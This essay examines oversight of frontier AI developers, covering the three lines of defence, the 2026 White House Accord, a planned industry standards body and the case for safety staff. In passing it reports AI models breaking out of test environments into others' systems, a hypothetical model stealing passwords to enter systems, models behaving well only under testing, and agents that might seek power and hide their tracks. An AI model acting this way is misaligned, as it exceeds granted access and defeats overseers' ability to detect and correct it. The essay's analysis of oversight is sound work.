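# Oversight of AI development by the industry itself, and the case for hiring safety staff at AI developers

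## What oversight of an AI developer consists of

Oversight of an AI developer consists of the arrangements that let people other than a model's builders learn that the model is dangerous and have it changed, delayed or withdrawn. These people include safety staff, internal auditors and board directors inside the company, and hired auditors, invited testers and government officials outside it. In some industries, the law determines much of how oversight works. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes two examples. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols to the regulator before they test. AI developers have so far chosen most of their own arrangements.

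The companies that matter most here are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. The cutoff is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts as frontier any general-purpose system within a year of the state of the art. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety policies of twelve companies and reserves the label "frontier five" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement, in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them as Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, the chipmaker Nvidia and SpaceX, representing Elon Musk's xAI.

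Brundage and colleagues sort the harms that oversight should prevent into four groups. People can misuse a model, for instance for cyberattacks. A model can do damage nobody intended, through error or because it pursues the wrong goal. Someone can steal the model or its users' data. Harm can also build up through ordinary use, as when people become addicted to a chatbot. Companies' published safety frameworks, which state which capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them, deal mainly with catastrophe. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual categories as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattack, and advanced autonomous behaviour. Small versions of the last two have already happened. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'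 Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents of their own.

A careful company could miss a fault like that. New capabilities can appear without warning as models grow, and nobody can test for all of them. Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, adds that laboratory results may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in the world, and that most tests show what a model does but not why. Such tests would not detect a model that behaved well only while being tested.

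Incentives can also lead a developer to tolerate a fault. The people who test a model during training are often the people who built it and want it released. Pausing is expensive for the developer, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Competition adds to the pressure. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out roughly every 110 days.

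### One model, from training to daily use

Suppose a developer is training a model with a fault that nobody has seen yet. When the model gets stuck on a task, it searches for exposed passwords and uses them to enter systems without permission.

During training, only the company can see the model. Researchers test unfinished versions at intervals, and safety staff may also run tests. If a researcher or safety employee catches the model with a password it found, for example, the research lead can change the training and an executive can stop the run. Outsiders have no information to examine unless an employee shares it.

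Next the company's own staff use the model, which Kwon and Casper call internal deployment. The fault could do real harm here before any customer uses the model. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and they may let a model read and change private code and launch training runs. Every employee who uses the model now has a chance to notice the fault, as do the security staff who read its logs, and executives can cut off the model's access. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to appear inside companies first, and think some may never be released. Outsiders depend on the company for information about internal use. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that cover it, requiring regular risk summaries and incident reports within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Kwon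 and Casper found that, as of January 2026, neither law gave the state an independent way to verify the summaries.

When a company is deciding whether to release a model, outside evaluators may also have access to it, usually at the company's invitation, and so may the US government. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A wider voluntary framework for government review followed in August 2026, but the White House did not publish its text, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. An evaluator who sees the model use a stolen password can tell the company, and perhaps the public, but the executives or the board decide whether to stop the launch unless the government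 intervenes. In June 2026, the US government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market while the company and the government strengthened their security, Fortune (2026) reported.

After a model's release, users, researchers, journalists and competitors can all find a fault in it. The company can patch, restrict or withdraw the model if it runs only on servers the company controls. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, nobody can recall them. Outsiders are therefore best placed to notice a fault when much of the chance to prevent harm has passed, and they may never learn of a fault that does its damage inside the company.

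### Advising, checking, deciding and enforcing

A statement that the safety team "reviewed" a model could describe very different powers. An adviser makes a recommendation, such as delaying the launch by a month. A checker establishes facts, such as whether the company ran the intrusion tests that its framework promises and whether those tests could have caught the password habit. A decider chooses whether to delay the launch. An enforcer imposes the delay on a decider who doesn't want it, as a board can by dismissing a chief executive or a government can by imposing export controls.

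Advice and checking produce information, which prevents harm only if somebody with authority uses it. A company could double its safety staff and get better advice and tests without changing who has the power to launch.

Checking decisions also conflicts with making them, because someone who sets the limits on risk cannot give an independent opinion on whether those limits work. *The Three Lines Model*, guidance that the Institute of Internal Auditors published in 2020, counts risk staff who set policy or design controls as part of management.

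### The lines of defence

Large companies in other industries have a standard way to assign these jobs, called the "three lines of defence" model. It probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s and spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes what the model would look like at an AI company.

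The first line is the managers who build the product and run its safety controls. At an AI developer, these are research leads and product managers, up to the chief scientist or chief technology officer. In the imaginary case, they would test for intrusion, train the model to leave passwords alone and limit the systems it could access. The second line is the risk, legal and compliance staff. They supply expertise that researchers lack and challenge the researchers' work, but they too belong to management.

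The third line is internal audit, which in corporate governance means a specific unit that examines whether the company's risk management works, takes no part in running it, and reports directly to the board of directors. Outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives choose to tell them. If the chief risk officer reports that the danger of intrusion is low, the head of internal audit can tell the board whether the method behind that report is sound. Gomez and colleagues describe three levels that auditors could examine. For the password fault, they might ask whether the intrusion tests reflect how the model behaves, whether the logs and alarms around it would catch a break-in, and whether the people who approved the launch followed the company's own rules. Findings about the model become outdated fastest, because models and the methods for defeating their safeguards change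 quickly.

Safety staff, the employees whose main job is to find, measure or reduce harm from the company's models, don't fit neatly into this scheme. Many of them design and run controls, which puts them with the builders. Schuett thought that technical safety and ethics teams could challenge the builders, but observed that they rarely see risk management as their job, and on balance advised companies to give that work to others. A developer can therefore employ many safety researchers and have nobody whose job is to check their work. An internal team separate from the people who run the controls would do that checking, and the Accord calls for one as part of its four layers. Such a team has the independence of internal audit only if it answers to the board rather than to the executives whose controls it tests.

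There is little evidence that all this reduces risk. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation had adopted the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole works. Research on internal audit alone is more encouraging. One survey, of audit heads at 37 German multinationals, found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. However, the survey measured only perceptions, and the companies were quite unlike AI developers. Critics say that risk staff sit too close to the people chasing profit and often lack the skill to challenge them. They also warn that the model can create a false sense of security, since "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett replies that results depend on how a company implements the model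 and whom it hires. That is plausible, but it also makes it hard to show that the model doesn't work.

Internal audit would be particularly difficult for AI developers because it slows decisions, executives can influence it informally, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Few developers have promised to try it. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025 scored zero for internal audit in their safety frameworks, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia among them. Those scores measure what the companies wrote down, and their practice may be better or worse.

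External auditors and the state oversee a developer from outside the company. An outside evaluator tests a model, while an external auditor has the broader job of examining whether the company's controls work and whether it has kept its stated commitments. Brundage and colleagues want such auditors to see confidential material, including records of how the company makes safety decisions, because outsiders have good reason to distrust firms that are "checking their own homework". Schuett regards external audit as a complement to internal audit, since visiting auditors may lack context and usually see the company only at one point in time. Neither internal nor external auditors can compel a company to act on a finding, but the state can if it has the legal power and knows enough to use it.

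### Why independence matters

Suppose four layers of oversight could each catch the password fault before it reaches the public: the team that runs the controls, an internal checking team, an external auditor and a committee of the board. If each layer misses the fault 30% of the time (a made-up figure) and the misses are independent, the chance that all four miss it is only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. Stix and colleagues recommend this kind of protection, a "Swiss cheese" defence in which each layer covers holes in the others.

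Now suppose all four layers rely on the same test report, which is wrong 30% of the time, and they miss the fault only when the report is wrong. The chance that all four miss it is then 30%, the same as with a single layer.

Real companies will fall somewhere between. Let *s* be the chance that shared information hides the fault from every layer. Otherwise, each layer misses the fault independently with probability *q*. Each layer still misses 30% of the time overall, so *s* + (1 − *s*)*q* = 0.3. The chance that all four layers miss is *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*⁴, and adding a fifth layer changes the exponent to five.

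| Chance that shared information hides the fault | All four layers miss | All five layers miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% |

If all four layers miss the same 5% of problems, they are almost seven times as likely to fail as fully independent layers, and adding a fifth with the same blind spot barely helps. At that point, a company gains far more from a new source of information than from another group reviewing the existing one.

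The different people who oversee an AI developer are likely to share blind spots. Schuett relays a warning from research on the three lines model that risk staff may not realise they see only what the builders choose to show them. Directors depend on executives in the same way, and Brundage and colleagues note that outside auditors also rely heavily on what the company provides in less demanding audits. What overseers can find therefore depends largely on their access. Gomez and colleagues describe a range of access from policies and organisation charts, through internal reports and staff interviews, to logs and code. An auditor who can search the logs might find a stolen password that the company's report on intrusion tests left out.

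## The case that companies can police themselves

The case for self-regulation starts from the access developers have to their own systems and staff. A developer's employees can search every log, question the people who trained a model and rerun a test overnight, while an outside inspector has to ask for each of these things and then understand the answer. It therefore seems sensible to make the developer responsible for safety and let it work out the details. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence took this view, declaring in its opening lines that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

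President Donald Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" when he announced the Accord on 29 September 2026. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, credited the president's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Vice President JD Vance spoke the same day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. These remarks are mostly slogans, but serious arguments support them.

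One argument for self-policing is that the government would struggle to match what the companies know. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models before release, but some of the people planning a new industry standards body doubt that it has the resources to keep up as testing gets more complex, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. This is a good reason to have developers do much of the testing, but a weaker reason to let them decide what counts as passing, since they also want the model released.

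Another argument is that rules become outdated quickly. A regulation can take years to write, while major models have come out a few months apart. A rule that names a particular test may still require it long after models have learned to pass it, and companies would then put their effort into compliance instead of new dangers. A company can rewrite its own policy in a week. The Accord follows this reasoning. It prescribes no tests and commits the companies to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve. The drawback is that a text general enough to apply to several generations of models is also very hard to violate.

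Supporters also expect the market to punish careless developers. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said at the White House that "Safety is how trust is earned." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed that the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts has good reason to avoid a supplier whose agents break into computer systems, and a developer that loses such customers loses revenue immediately, without any court ruling.

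There is some evidence of this pressure. Basu reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", yet still laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Investors had read about months of security failures by then, but neither company seems to have expected them to stay away.

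Market discipline would also be limited even if customers were more attentive. A company can lose no more than it is worth, and its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, other people would suffer nearly all of the harm. The market argument is therefore strongest for frequent, visible faults, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, and weakest for the rare catastrophes that companies' safety frameworks mainly address.

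The last argument is that if the United States slows its AI developers and China doesn't slow its own, the most capable models might end up being Chinese, and American rules wouldn't apply to them. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose introduction Sacks co-signed, described AI as a race for global dominance. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and that on the day of the signing he promised not to "stifle" the technology.

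The strength of the China argument against regulation depends on what the regulation would require. The United States could lose its lead if companies had to pause training for a year. But requiring them to hire an auditor would cost about as much as hiring one voluntarily, which all six signatories have agreed to do. Against measures like this, the China argument rests on the extra burden of paperwork and enforcement, and on the fear that modest rules will grow into heavy ones.

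### The White House Accord

Six executives signed the Accord alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and is one page long, plus a page of signatures. It followed the companies' disclosures of break-ins by their models.

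Each company agreed to set up four layers of "controls and audits", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

1. **Controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples. The company also makes sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
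2. **An internal checking team.** The company empowers a team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An outside check.** An independent "external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the same controls work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors oversees the people who run the controls and the people who check them, receives reports from both, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

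This design is sensible for a one-page proposal. It is close to the three lines of defence that large companies use elsewhere, with an outside auditor added. In the earlier example of an imaginary model that steals passwords when it gets stuck, engineers in the first layer would test for this behaviour and restrict the systems the model could reach. The internal team would check whether those tests and restrictions worked, and the outside auditor would check again. The directors would hear from all three groups, so an executive could not play down the fault simply by editing one report.

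However, the checks in the second and third layers are narrow. Both test whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If it decides to test for stolen passwords once a year and does so, the auditor can truthfully report that the control works. An auditor would need an outside standard to conclude that once a year is too seldom, and the Accord doesn't supply one. The third layer also lets a company choose an evaluator, whose job is narrower, instead of an auditor. The Accord doesn't mention delaying or withdrawing a model in any of the layers. A committee that must ensure problems get fixed may well need that power, but each company can decide whether to grant it.

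The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump also said, "It's almost like a constitution, in a way," and called it "a form of protection", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Unlike the Accord, a constitution can usually be enforced in court. The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would carry them out whether or not anyone required it. Amodei called the pact "a start".

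People who generally dislike regulation reacted favourably, with some reserve. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) described the commitment as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### The December deadlines

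The September text gave no dates. On 4 October Trump announced a government task force, the "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). It had adopted a charter by mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On 3 December its leaders met the six signatories, and that evening the White House published deadlines, which Stan lists.

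| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Create an internal safety-monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Take on an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a dated roadmap for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee for a compliance review |

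Supporters of self-regulation can fairly count this as progress. In about nine weeks, and without a vote in Congress, five deadlines were added to what had been a page of general promises. A company that has no auditor on 1 January will clearly have missed one of them. Under the Accord as the executives signed it, nobody could have identified a failure so clearly.

Most of the dates are deadlines for setting things up. As Stan points out, there is no deadline for an auditor to finish, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December and receive its first report in 2028 without breaking its commitment. The wording on the board is even softer. According to the White House statement, as quoted from a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to have" its committee meet, so a company whose directors don't meet until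 March could still say that it had aimed for January.

The order of the deadlines is also odd. Companies must hire an auditor a month before they need minimum standards for the auditor to check. The board committee's first review is due on the same day as the standards, so the directors may have little to review except whether the standards exist. The standards are also internal, and the published commitments do not specify who decides whether they are high enough or whether the six companies' minimums have to match.

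The auditor's job also changed in a small but important way. In September the companies agreed to have an outsider assess whether their controls worked. Under the December statement, they are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". This might be loose drafting. Read literally, the new wording could mean more work, since someone who monitors a model may have to keep watching it. It could also mean less, if the auditor tests the model and never examines the controls or the people who run them. The contracts will determine which duties the auditor has, and the companies have not promised to publish them. The roadmap is the only one of the five commitments that they must announce.

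### The industry's joint bodies

A company that polices itself carefully can fall behind one that doesn't, as Google might if it spent an extra month testing a model while Meta released a rival. Common standards would reduce this problem if everyone followed them, and frontier developers have tried more than once to write some.

The older attempt is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in July 2023 to work on the safety of frontier models and on industry standards. These competitors set it up to cooperate, not to police each other. According to 李, one person who had been involved in the forum's work told The Information's reporters that founding a new body may not solve the problem, and that companies and policymakers sometimes do it to have an answer when people are worried.

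The newer attempt is more ambitious. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI instead of a new federal agency, 金融界 reported in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that supervises American brokerage firms. In mid-September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

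Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted the government involved. The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public and private regulator, but the draft did not win enough support inside the administration, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 adds that it stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. By late September they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. At least three leading developers therefore asked for more supervision than they got, which suggests that not all of the industry was demanding self-regulation.

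The working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its planners want it to do four things:

- support tests by outsiders before a model's release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices;
- decide who is qualified to audit a model or a developer.

The last two would fill gaps in the Accord, which has companies hire auditors but doesn't define who qualifies. The planners had not agreed on whether the body should also test models itself. Some wanted it to add tests to those the Commerce Department's center already runs, and the division of work between the two was unsettled.

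It was also unclear who would run the body. The three companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan, a former venture capitalist, advised the White House on AI until June 2026. 李 lists other people under discussion for the senior posts, including Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The companies had not formally approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer have been under consideration. Neither Stan nor 李 reports who would pay for the body. If the founders do, it will rely on the companies it judges for its budget. There was no sign of a launch by early December.

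The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. American law requires most brokerage firms to belong to FINRA. FINRA can fine its members and bar people from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it and approves its rules. Brokers obey FINRA largely because they can't trade with the public otherwise. Nobody has set out what powers the AI body would have, and without government backing it would have no obvious way to make a developer join or to stop one from leaving. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. If those developers are left out, the standards would bind the three companies that volunteered but not competitors that might be less careful.

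The opposite worry is that the body would be too powerful. Three large companies would define a "frontier" model and write the tests it has to pass. Some people in the industry fear that these standards could shut out smaller rivals, particularly open-source developers. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent such arrangements. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that the three firms did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, while American regulators were already signalling scepticism about granting one, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane may be right about shared tests and incident reports, but an agreement among competitors to slow down together would be much harder to defend.

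### Who can punish a broken promise

The most obvious objection is that nobody can penalise a company for breaking its word. If a company hires no auditor by 31 December, the task force can complain, but the Accord provides for no fine or loss of permission to operate. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal rules, describes the present system as "no referee, no rulebook, no accountability". The philanthropist Bill Gates said in September 2026 that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it.

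Defenders reply that a promise without a penalty clause can still have consequences, such as damage to a company's reputation. Customers, employees and investors can leave a company that breaks a prominent promise, and the executives signed this one personally, with the president beside them. Suppose, using made-up figures, that skipping a safety check would save a developer $300 million by getting a model out a month earlier, but would lose it $2 billion in business if the public found out. A company that cared only about money would run the check if it thought the chance of discovery was above 15%. If the chance were 5%, the loss would have to exceed $6 billion for the company to run the check.

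How well reputation works depends on how much outsiders can see, and the Accord does little to help them see more. Its auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and nothing in the four layers requires anyone to publish what they find. Reputation also works poorly when every supplier has the same fault. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed testing incidents, so a customer who wanted to punish one of them had few alternatives without such incidents. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. But that worry is about the whole industry, and a single careful company can do little to escape it.

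The best of the replies is that contracts can turn a voluntary commitment into one that a court can enforce. A bank or a hospital that buys access to a model can write the four layers into the agreement, so that the company breaches the contract if it drops its auditor. Existing law against deceiving consumers and investors may also apply if a company falsely says that it has an independent auditor. Contracts help only if buyers care enough to insist on these terms and are large enough to get them. The federal government is an obvious candidate, but *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* puts the Pentagon's spending on bringing in commercial AI at nearly $200 million in 2025, less than 1% of the sum that OpenAI was trying to raise the following autumn.

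Finally, companies that expect a scandal to bring strict laws have a reason to prevent one. The Accord's sentence about codifying its steps is a reminder that legislation is possible. The government also showed that it can act without new legislation when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. However, that case involved security rather than a broken promise, and an administration that can improvise penalties may apply them unevenly.

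The threat also has to be believable, and the people who would have to carry it out have mostly said they would rather not. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that when he revived government review of frontier models before release, in June 2026, he made it voluntary. The draft order for a regulator stalled after two chief executives objected, and both later signed the Accord. People who run or invest in AI companies also made some of the biggest personal donations that MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with the president, received in 2025, including $25 million from Brockman and his wife. A federal law is still possible, especially after a serious accident, but a company that planned only for the next year or two could reasonably conclude that missing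 a deadline would bring little more than bad publicity.

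## The case for hiring more safety staff at developers

When outsiders can do little to punish a careless developer, much depends on who works there. People can support bigger safety teams without trusting the executives. Several supporters want safety staff in place because they think the industry is handling the risk badly.

### What safety staff do

Safety staff test models for dangerous capabilities, train them to behave, build safeguards around them, monitor how people use them, write reports on the risks and advise executives on release. The imaginary model that steals passwords when it gets stuck shows how these jobs differ.

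Testers look for faults in a model before they do damage. They might put the model in a practice network, leave a password in an old file and set a task that the model can't finish without the password. Their colleagues can then work on the faults they find. In 2026, OpenAI concluded from its testing of GPT-6 Astra that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That met the "Critical" threshold in the company's safety framework, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company strengthened its protections against harmful hacking as a result.

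The staff who train the model try to remove the fault, which they could do by rewarding the model for stopping to ask for access and penalising it for using a password nobody gave it. If this works, the fault is gone wherever the model runs, including on computers the company doesn't control. But the model might learn to leave passwords alone only in situations like those in its training. Other staff therefore build safeguards that still work when the training fails, such as a separate program that blocks dangerous requests or a limit on the systems the model can reach.

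Testing can improve these protections too. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks, received an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the model rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening when OpenAI had switched off the separate blocking programs. Only people at OpenAI could fix this flaw, and after SecureBio reported it, they supplied a corrected version that refused every such request. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The versions with full protections had refused all along, so the flaw might never have hurt anyone, but it left the blocking programs as the only defence.

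Monitoring staff look for faults that the testers missed. Users give a model far more varied tasks than testers can invent, so the first sign of the password fault may be an alert from one customer's account. The monitoring staff can suspend the account and pass the case to the testers, who can add it to the tests for the next model.

Safety staff bring these findings to decision-makers through reports and advice. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its November release, covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, along with safeguards and the company's own use of the model. To write such a report, staff must record which tests they ran, so a reader may notice if one is missing. Advisers present the findings to whoever approves the launch and can recommend going ahead, waiting, or releasing the model to fewer people.

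A company that hired for only one of these jobs would gain little. If it had fifty testers and two people to fix what they found, it would mostly find faults that it didn't have the staff to fix.

### What insiders can do that outsiders can't

Much safety research needs the newest models, and at first only their developers have them. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators among the advantages of working at one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a way of correcting bad behaviour on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before Anthropic had given it most of its usual safety training. Nobody could have run that experiment without Anthropic's cooperation.

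Insiders also have a shorter route from a finding to a change in the product. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, which a researcher wrote shortly before joining a frontier developer's safety team, explains that an outsider's idea helps only if somebody at the company reads it, thinks it good enough to change plans for, and uses it, whereas an insider has a manager whose job includes persuading the right people. If dangerous models arrive soon, outside research will have less time to spread, so the shorter route will matter more.

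Some of this influence comes from decisions too small to reach a board, such as whether to spend another day on a strange test result. However, the same researcher warns that changing a whole company's priorities is probably far harder than newcomers expect, and 80,000 Hours advises against taking a job mainly to change the culture. It still thinks Anthropic's 2023 safety framework influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar ones within a year. If so, the few people who wrote the first framework affected three companies, though the other two might have written theirs anyway.

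Employees can give earlier warning than anyone else. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for 22 days before its release, whereas OpenAI's staff could test it during training.

Boards and regulators need people who understand how developers train and test models, and most such people have worked for a developer. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the example of Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. A safety team therefore also trains people who will later oversee the company, though some of them may still own shares in it.

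Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, brought this kind of expertise to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. He joined to serve on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company manages risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave a subjective estimate of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI: 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He worries that AI could fully automate AI research within several months to several years, which might make models improve very rapidly. He also worries that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and cover their tracks.

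Christiano doesn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to make this risk acceptable, and wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. He joined because developers can do a lot by themselves, such as strengthening their protections, slowing down where necessary, publishing evidence about the risks and working towards shared standards. He puts the three-year risk at 15% and thinks most people could die if the worst happened, so even cutting the risk by a twentieth, to 14.25%, would be worth a career.

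His reasoning supports putting experts inside developers, but it applies only partly to ordinary staff, who lack a director's authority. He also wants the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and hiring an expert doesn't count as either.

### Ten people at a careless company

Christiano hopes that OpenAI will "rise to the occasion". In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research imagines a developer that probably won't. The company is in a great hurry, and its leaders occasionally talk about AI risk but don't take seriously the danger that a model will pursue goals of its own. Ten employees do take this danger seriously, but they have a small budget and little political capital, and can continue only as long as letting them work is easier than firing them.

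Shlegeris thinks that these ten could still reduce the risk substantially if they were thoughtful. Many start-ups let employees do whatever they take the initiative to do, so the ten could add protections that need few resources, provided their colleagues didn't have to change how they work. They could also collect evidence that persuades other people to take the danger seriously. Many other researchers worried about the danger would be working elsewhere and could prepare research for the ten to use. Shlegeris concludes that every major developer should have at least a few such employees.

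The first few people working on any problem tend to add the most. Suppose each employee has a 10% chance of spotting a particular fault (a made-up figure), independently of the others. A company with nobody looking is certain to miss it.

| Employees looking for the fault | Chance that all of them miss it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 30 | 4% |

The first ten employees cut the chance of a miss by 65 percentage points, the next ten by 23 and the ten after that by 8. Real colleagues share information and blind spots, so later hires would probably add even less. Shlegeris makes a similar point about Anthropic, where many people would already try to put reasonable protections in place, so one more makes much less difference. On this view, new safety staff would do the most good at the company that has the fewest, though it may also be the least interested in hiring them.

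Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that the ten would have so much freedom. He thought that almost anything useful affects other people's work, since even getting information from other teams takes up their time. He also thought Shlegeris was generous to suggest that the ten might get 3% of the company's computing power. Ten people among 1,000 researchers would start with a claim to 1%, and Shah guessed that they would end up with about 0.3%, because their work would be less useful to the company than other researchers'.

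Shah still thought that they could do useful safety work with 0.3%. He had more doubt about whether the company would happen to have the right ten people, since ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't achieve much. Others in the discussion agreed that some of the ten would need drive and political skill that are unusual in the field. With that condition, the claim is more plausible but applies to fewer teams. A careless company might gain more from one person who can get other teams to cooperate than from several more researchers.

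### Who should take these jobs

Whether someone worried about AI should work for a developer is a harder question than whether safety staff are useful. The verdict of 80,000 Hours is "it's complicated". It first published its guide in June 2023 and revised it substantially in August 2024. It thinks that some jobs at frontier developers are among the best available for reducing the risk of catastrophe, and it picks out four kinds:

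- technical safety research and engineering;
- some research and advocacy on how to govern AI;
- designing company policies for releasing models safely;
- information security, such as preventing the theft of a model's weights.

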